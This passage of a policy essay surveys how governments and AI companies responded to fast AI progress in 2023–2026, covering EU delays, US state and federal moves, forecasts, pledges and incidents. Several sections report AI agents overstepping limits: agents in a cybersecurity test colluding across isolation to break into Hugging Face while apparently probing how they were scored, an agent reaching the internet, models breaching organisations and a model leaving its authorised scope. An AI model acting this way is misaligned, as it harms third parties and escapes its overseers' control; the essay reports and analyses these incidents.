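| First postponed EU duties take effect | December 2027 | 60 | 8.6 | 15 | Binding |

The true number of doublings probably lies between the two columns. METR's time horizons imply about 7.5 doublings in the 36 months to March 2026. At that pace, they would have doubled about nine times in the 44 months before the European Commission could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. That is not very different from the roughly 13 doublings in components per chip during American statisticians' delay over computer prices, although that delay lasted 18 years.

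The AI Act was fairly quick by the standards of European law. It took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 52 for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that draft mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023.

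### When governments recognised the trend

The early documents make it hard to argue that institutions were slow to recognize AI's growth. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold above any model publicly known at the time, so the White House must have expected training runs to keep growing. The order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release but almost five and a half years after OpenAI published its 2018 data on training compute, which is a long lag for a quantity that doubled every few months.

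Britain offers a cleaner test because its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, publishes its own measurements. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. By May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had found that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months. The recognition lag was therefore at most 14 months, or two to three and a half doublings, whereas the International Energy Agency took about 18 years to project rising solar installations.

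The British institute can test models itself, as NASA could test the first integrated circuits. But no one has to act on its measurements, and in September 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

### The retreat from early rules

President Trump revoked the American order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Britain renamed its safety institute that month to emphasise security, and the United States renamed its own in June to refer to standards and innovation.

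The federal government then tried to limit what the states could do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the following February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it failed in the state Senate.

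In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat drafted a bill that would have frozen many state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

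Several states made binding rules for AI, although the federal government did not. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act three months after California's law was signed. Illinois had already passed a narrower law, signed in August 2024, that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

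The EU kept its AI law but delayed the duties on high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The first group of duties had been due in August 2026, so it was delayed by 16 months, or 2.3 to 4 doublings. Companies and standards bodies have more time to prepare, but the systems they are preparing for will be more capable than those expected under the original timetable.

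### Forecasters' errors in both directions

Specialists have often underestimated AI's progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

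Forecasts of general AI are harder to judge because nobody can yet check them. In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By late 2024 they expected it in 2031, according to Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). In late July 2026 the estimate was October 2032, even though test scores had risen rapidly since 2024. Some forecasters evidently thought they had expected general AI too soon, although the later date does not prove the earlier forecast wrong.

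In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median forecast of 2050 for the arrival of general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the 18-year gap between the two forecasts comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Policymakers could plan for very different futures depending on which forecast they consulted.

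Developers have erred more clearly on the optimistic side. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", a weaker claim about a much smaller group of firms.

These errors may be compatible. Experts underestimated how quickly models would master tests, while some enthusiasts overestimated how quickly that ability would change ordinary work. Shifting every AI forecast towards faster progress would therefore correct the first error but worsen the second.

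### Developers' pledges and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023 that promised a pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the commitment when keeping it required little sacrifice, and weakened it as its models approached the abilities that might have required more.

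Five months later, an incident forced OpenAI to stop some of its work. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They appeared to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

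| Decision | Reason | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it plans to deploy | Review after the Hugging Face attack | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The same review | Started again on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
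| Anthropic delays pretraining its next flagship model | Stronger safeguards, without a particular incident | Continuing until at least January 2027 |

OpenAI's pauses have ended. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the company resumed work in October, it used teams of agents to try to escape its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and cut off internet access. By late October it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

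The September pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of frontier models, and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is less than a tenth of one doubling period. The pause gave governments almost no extra time, but it was meant to repair security, so its short length does not mean it failed. In a more lasting decision, OpenAI shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests.

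Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved pretraining from November to January and will extend the delay if security has not improved enough. The delay is still only a fifth to a third of a doubling time, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also reassigned dozens of engineers from improving models to security and safety work, which may matter more than the delay.

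### Calls for outside limits

Developers also began to ask for limits that would apply to their competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and it explained that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

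On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and within nine hours the heads of the four largest laboratories had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump as obstacles to a slowdown.

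Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page document commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and oversight by their boards. The companies could announce these commitments at once, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, like the testing of frontier models that Trump had ordered in June.

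The executives repeated their appeal on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei now proposed that Congress require independent audits, allow regulators to block dangerous models, and consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. That wait would last about a quarter to three-quarters of a doubling. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, summarises the eleven weeks between the two appeals as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

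David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could afford the fixed costs and small ones could not. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale eleven days before the essay. But a rule can be necessary even if it benefits a company, and Amodei opposes letting compliance shield developers from lawsuits.

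The companies have also struggled to keep voluntary promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes what they have done but says that they have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He adds that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, which suggests that a binding law may produce paperwork without changing how a company works.

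### What followed in Washington

On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its charter includes the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

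Clayton explained why the task force was considering mandatory reporting by citing a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His language was firmer than the accord's, but it had not become a rule by early December.

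The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

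The November elections could lead to further changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing and content of any law uncertain.

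The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced in July. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

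### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange pre-release testing methods for models before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

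Afterwards Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included the agreement. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

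Trump also said that he and Xi wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The incident channel could still be useful without definitions, because two governments can warn each other about an attack before they agree on how to prevent one.

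### Three readings of the record

A common claim is that institutions are slow to recognize an exponential technology and then change fast. The autumn of 2026 best fits the claim about fast change. Within 22 days, rival executives called for a slower pace, six companies signed an accord, the United States and China agreed to talk, and Trump announced a task force. The claim about slow recognition fits poorly, because Britain had spent money within five months of ChatGPT's release, China had binding rules in less than nine months, and the United States ordered companies to report on large models within a year.

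The US federal government acted early on AI, then retreated, then reacted to incidents. The retreat had more to do with a change of president than with new evidence about AI. Anthropic followed a similar course when it promised in 2023 to pause if necessary, withdrew the promise in early 2026 and delayed its next model that November. China and California did not follow this pattern. China continued to add rules, while California vetoed one bill and passed a narrower one a year later.

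The accord, the US–China talks and most of what executives promised have amounted mostly to voluntary statements and brought little binding change, but the EU and the states have made binding changes. The EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so in early December it was too soon to tell how strictly the Commission would use them.

For the United States, the second reading best explains when events happened, and the third best describes what they produced. Across countries, institutional responses look more like the divergence Nagar and Eaves predicted than a single response at different speeds.

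### What triggered the responses

Scandals and foreign rivalry have helped prompt AI policy, as they did chip policy. The table shows how quickly several responses followed an event, though the order alone does not prove that the event caused the response.

| Event in 2026 | Response | Days between them | Binding on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in, 16 July | OpenAI announces a training pause | 33 | No |
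| Amodei calls for a slower pace, 12 September | White House accord | 17 | No |
| The New York Times reports on Nvidia's chief executive, 29 October | New rule on Chinese access to AI chips | 18 | Yes |
| Anthropic reveals an AI-discovered attack on new encryption standards, 30 November | Officials and companies discuss the threat | 3 | No |

The only binding response in the table followed a spying scandal. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. The loophole and the rivalry with China both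 predated the scandal, but the scandal made it harder for officials to leave the rules unchanged. The Watergate affair had a similar effect on privacy legislation in 1974.

The reaction in the encryption case was faster but weaker. Experts noted that the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, and three days after the disclosure the government said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A calm assessment was probably the right response to that kind of discovery.

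The agent incidents have no close equivalent in the chip's history. At Hugging Face, the AI systems carried out the break-in themselves, which required skills that models had lacked a few years earlier. Rising capability therefore affected the timing of this response more directly than rising chip density affected the timing of the Privacy Act or the trade agreement with Japan. The incident also depended on how OpenAI had isolated its agents, so no one could have predicted the July date from a capability forecast alone.
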